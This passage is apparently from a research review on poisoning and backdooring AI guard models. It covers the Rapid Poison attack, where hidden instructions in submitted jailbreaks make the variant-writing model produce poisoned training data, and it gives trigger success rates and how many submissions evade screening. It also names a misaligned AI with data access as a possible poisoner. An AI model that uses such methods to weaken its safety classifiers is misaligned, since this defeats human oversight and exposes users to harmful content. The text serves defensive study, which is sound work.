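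If the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant, poisoning is harder to spot in larger datasets. A developer who reads 500 random examples from the set of 33,000 has a $1-(1-32/33{,}000)^{500}$, or about 38%, chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. In a set of 1.19 million, the size the Qwen Team used for Qwen3Guard, the chance would be about 1%. Bowers and colleagues did not test sets that large, so 32 examples might not be enough to poison one.

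The researchers also tried the attack with Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of Anthropic's internal classifier datasets. The trigger worked on 67 of 100 new harmful texts after 32 poisoned examples and on all 100 after 128, with one training run for each number of examples. Neither poisoned version did much worse against a fixed set of jailbreaks, so the researchers think Anthropic might have deployed either one. Human attackers who adapted their methods might have noticed a weakness that the fixed set missed.

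The attacker in both studies could write examples and choose their labels. Bowers and colleagues have in mind a dishonest employee or a misaligned AI system with access to the training data. Few outsiders have that much control, but one common way of updating guard models gives them some.

### Retraining on attacks from the public

Rapid response is a method for updating a guard soon after someone finds a new way past it. Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed it in *Rapid Response* (2024) because defences meant to resist every attack kept failing. The developer collects a few successful jailbreaks from real use, and a language model writes many similar ones aimed at other harmful requests. The developer then fine-tunes the guard on these variants and on harmless prompts, and resets the threshold so that the guard refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

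Peng's team tested this on Llama Guard 2 with six kinds of jailbreak. After the developer saw one example of each kind, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on modified ones. Most of the benefit came from training on variants. The average success rate was 12% when the guard trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants of each kind.

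Adversarial training also adds successful attacks to a guard's training data, but the developer usually generates them, whereas in rapid response they come from strangers. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who learned how a developer's system worked might design attacks to exploit it.

### Rapid Poison

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can poison a guard model's training data only by submitting jailbreaks, without being able to change labels or harmless training examples. Each submission must still look like a working jailbreak, or the developer would have no reason to train on it. The attacker hides instructions in the submissions that cause the model that writes variants of them to produce training examples of the attacker's choosing.

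The main experiments used Llama Guard 4. The training set had 6,000 examples, half of them harmless prompts and half variants that Google's Gemini models wrote from 900 collected jailbreaks. The attacker controlled 18 of the 900. Gemini wrote three or four variants of each jailbreak, so at most about 60 examples, or 1% of the training set, came from the attacker. This is an upper limit because the hidden instructions did not always work.

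To plant a backdoor, the researchers chose a theme and kept it out of the poisoned examples, which were labeled "unsafe". The guard learned to treat the theme as a sign of safety. When the theme was a popular series of novels, the poisoned guard missed 87% of 100 harmful requests with references to the novels added. A guard trained without poisoned examples missed 6% of the same requests. The highest rate in the paper's abstract is 96%, for a theme that involved AI image tools.

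The trigger also worked on some jailbreaks of the kinds the guard had just trained on. With the novels as the theme, the guard missed 55% of one kind of jailbreak, compared with 0% for the clean guard. Results for other themes varied more. A short trigger that asked for natural-sounding writing got 73% of plain harmful requests past the guard but no enciphered ones. A longer version got 98% of the plain requests and 41% of the enciphered ones past it.

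The poisoned guards would probably have passed an ordinary accuracy check, because Huang and colleagues trained each one until it classified at least 90% of held-out examples correctly for every kind of jailbreak. When they added random text of the trigger's length to harmful prompts instead of the trigger, the guard still represented the prompts as unsafe internally, so the effect was specific to the trigger.

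Besides Llama Guard 4, the method planted backdoors in Prompt Guard 2, a detector with 86 million parameters, when the altered examples were placed directly in its training set. That version of the attack requires access to the training data, so it is weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

### Poisoning that blocks harmless requests

Huang and colleagues also used submitted jailbreaks to make Llama Guard 4 flag harmless text. An attacker might do this to disrupt a service or make it block any mention of a competitor. If the operator responds by raising the flagging threshold, more harmful requests also get through.

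| Harmless text the attacker targeted | Targeted text flagged | Other harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0–23% of the same questions in other formats |
| Text in JSON, a common data format | 100% | 0–8% of the same questions in other formats |
| Professional law questions | 98% | 8–28% of international law questions, at most 10% in unrelated subjects |
| Questions that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of questions that mention Claude |

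Clean guards flagged almost none of the questions in the first three rows. Across five school and university subjects, the attack made the guard flag an average of 78% of questions in the targeted subject and 5% in the others.

A developer is less likely to notice an attack with a narrower target. Keeping the target narrow required some knowledge of the developer's harmless training data. When the attacker's examples did not resemble that data, a guard that the attacker meant to block questions about ChatGPT also flagged 48% of questions about Claude. Attackers can easily get this knowledge when developers train on well-known public datasets.

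Broad attacks were weaker. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the guard flagged 39% to 50% of ordinary user queries, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% for the clean guard. The paper's introduction claims up to 88% at a rate of 1%. An operator would soon notice either level of false flagging.

### Checking the origin of data and weights

A publisher can compute a short code from a guard's weights file and sign it with a private key, so that anyone who downloads the file can check that it matches. None of these studies tests signatures. They would keep operators who check them from installing an altered re-upload by mistake, but they can't show that the publisher's own training data was clean.

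Data provenance means recording where each training example came from, who labelled it and which model generated it. A developer who discovers one poisoned example can then remove everything from the same source and retrain. Bowers and colleagues add that companies could restrict who can change the data. No published work tests either measure on guards. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues that defenders have the advantage in data poisoning because they can recheck both the dataset and the trained model. Outsiders can do some of this checking on open guards if the developer publishes the data along with the weights.

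Researchers disagree about whether a developer can repair a backdoored model without starting again. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which proposes rewriting training samples before a model is trained on them, says nobody knows how to remove a learned backdoor effectively. Tong and colleagues, however, largely removed one from a model that grades answers. Further training on clean data cut the trigger's success rate from 94% to 6%, and averaging the model's weights with those of a related model cut it to 0%. They did not try either repair on their poisoned guard. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* says further training on clean data is not enough.

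### Screening and limits on each source

Developers can screen submissions before training on them. Huang and colleagues had another language model inspect each submitted jailbreak. The model missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. An attacker who needed to get 18 poisoned submissions past this check would have to send about 175, and the developer would see more than 150 rejected attempts. For the best-disguised type, the miss rate was 24.1%, so about 75 submissions would be enough.

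Replacing the variant-writing model with MetaSecAlign, which is trained to ignore injected instructions, worked better. The poisoned guard's false alarm rate on law questions fell from 98% to 0%. That result may not hold against adaptive attacks, because Huang's team used fixed instructions, and Nasr and Carlini's team defeated MetaSecAlign with adaptive ones. The poisoning attack was much weaker without hidden instructions. At the same 1% poisoning rate, the guard flagged only 6% to 9.5% of questions that mentioned a targeted AI product.

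Screening a finished dataset can remove clean examples and still fail to stop an attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned image-and-caption data and reports that it also removed examples from collections that contained no poison. *Phantom Transfer* reports an attack that beat dataset-level defences, which it describes as stronger than any realistic one.

A cap on how much one source can contribute has not been tested on guards either. Going by the numbers above, the cap should be a fixed number of examples, not a percentage, because a limit of 0.1% would still allow 1,190 poisoned examples in a set of 1.19 million. If no source could supply more than ten examples, an attacker who needed 32 would have to control four sources, which is a small obstacle if a source is just a free account.

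Caps also make it harder to update a guard quickly. In Peng's fastest setting, all 1,000 variants of a new kind of jailbreak come from one observed example. An attacker who submitted that example could supply a sixth of the guard's new unsafe training data from one account. Waiting for several independent reports would reduce this risk but leave the guard open to a real attack for longer.

### Comparing a guard with its earlier version

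Developers can keep a frozen copy of the earlier guard, run it and each update on harmless text in many subjects and formats, and look for kinds of text that only the new version flags. This should expose most of the false alarms that Huang's team induced, since clean guards flagged almost none of the targeted questions. It won't expose a backdoor, because the test texts lack the trigger.

A developer could also keep the old guard running beside the new one and review any text that the old guard flags but the new one clears. An attacker's use of the trigger might produce such a disagreement. Jailbreaks that the new guard has correctly learned to catch should produce the reverse, where the new guard flags a text that the old one clears, so the suspicious cases may be few. Running both guards would double the computation, and the method would fail if both came from the same poisoned base model.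 Nobody appears to have tried it on a poisoned guard.

Hossain and colleagues compared the guard with a frozen copy of itself during fine-tuning and penalised changes in its internal activity along the directions that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. With this penalty, Granite Guardian's refusal rate recovered from 0% to 75%. They calculated the penalty on 80 ordinary prompts, so it may not prevent a guard from learning a backdoor that activates only in response to a trigger.

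### How practical these attacks are

The main uncertainty about Rapid Poison is whether an outsider could do it without knowing as much about the system as the researchers did. To test this, testers could run a rapid-response service for an open guard and feed it thousands of jailbreaks from ordinary users. Several teams with normal accounts would try to poison the guard without being told which model writes the variants or which harmless prompts the developer uses. The developer would apply screening, caps and the frozen comparison, and would update the guard every week for several months.

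Testers would record how many submissions each team needed, whether the developer noticed, and whether a backdoor survived later updates. If teams succeeded with a few dozen submissions and the backdoors lasted, developers would have to review new training data by hand, even though this would slow their response to real attacks. If most teams failed or were caught, dishonest insiders and contractors would be the larger concern, and restricting access to the data would matter more than screening public submissions.

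Testing whether a guard model can inherit a backdoor from its base model requires a separate experiment. Researchers could plant a backdoor in a small language model during its original training, fine-tune that model into a guard on clean safety data, and check whether the trigger still worked. If it did, even a careful guard developer would have to trust the company that trained the base model.

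Re-uploaded copies are the easiest to investigate. Someone could compare every public copy of the popular guard models with the publisher's files and examine any unexplained differences. Many differences would come from legitimate fine-tuning, but the number that remained unexplained would indicate how much operators need signatures.
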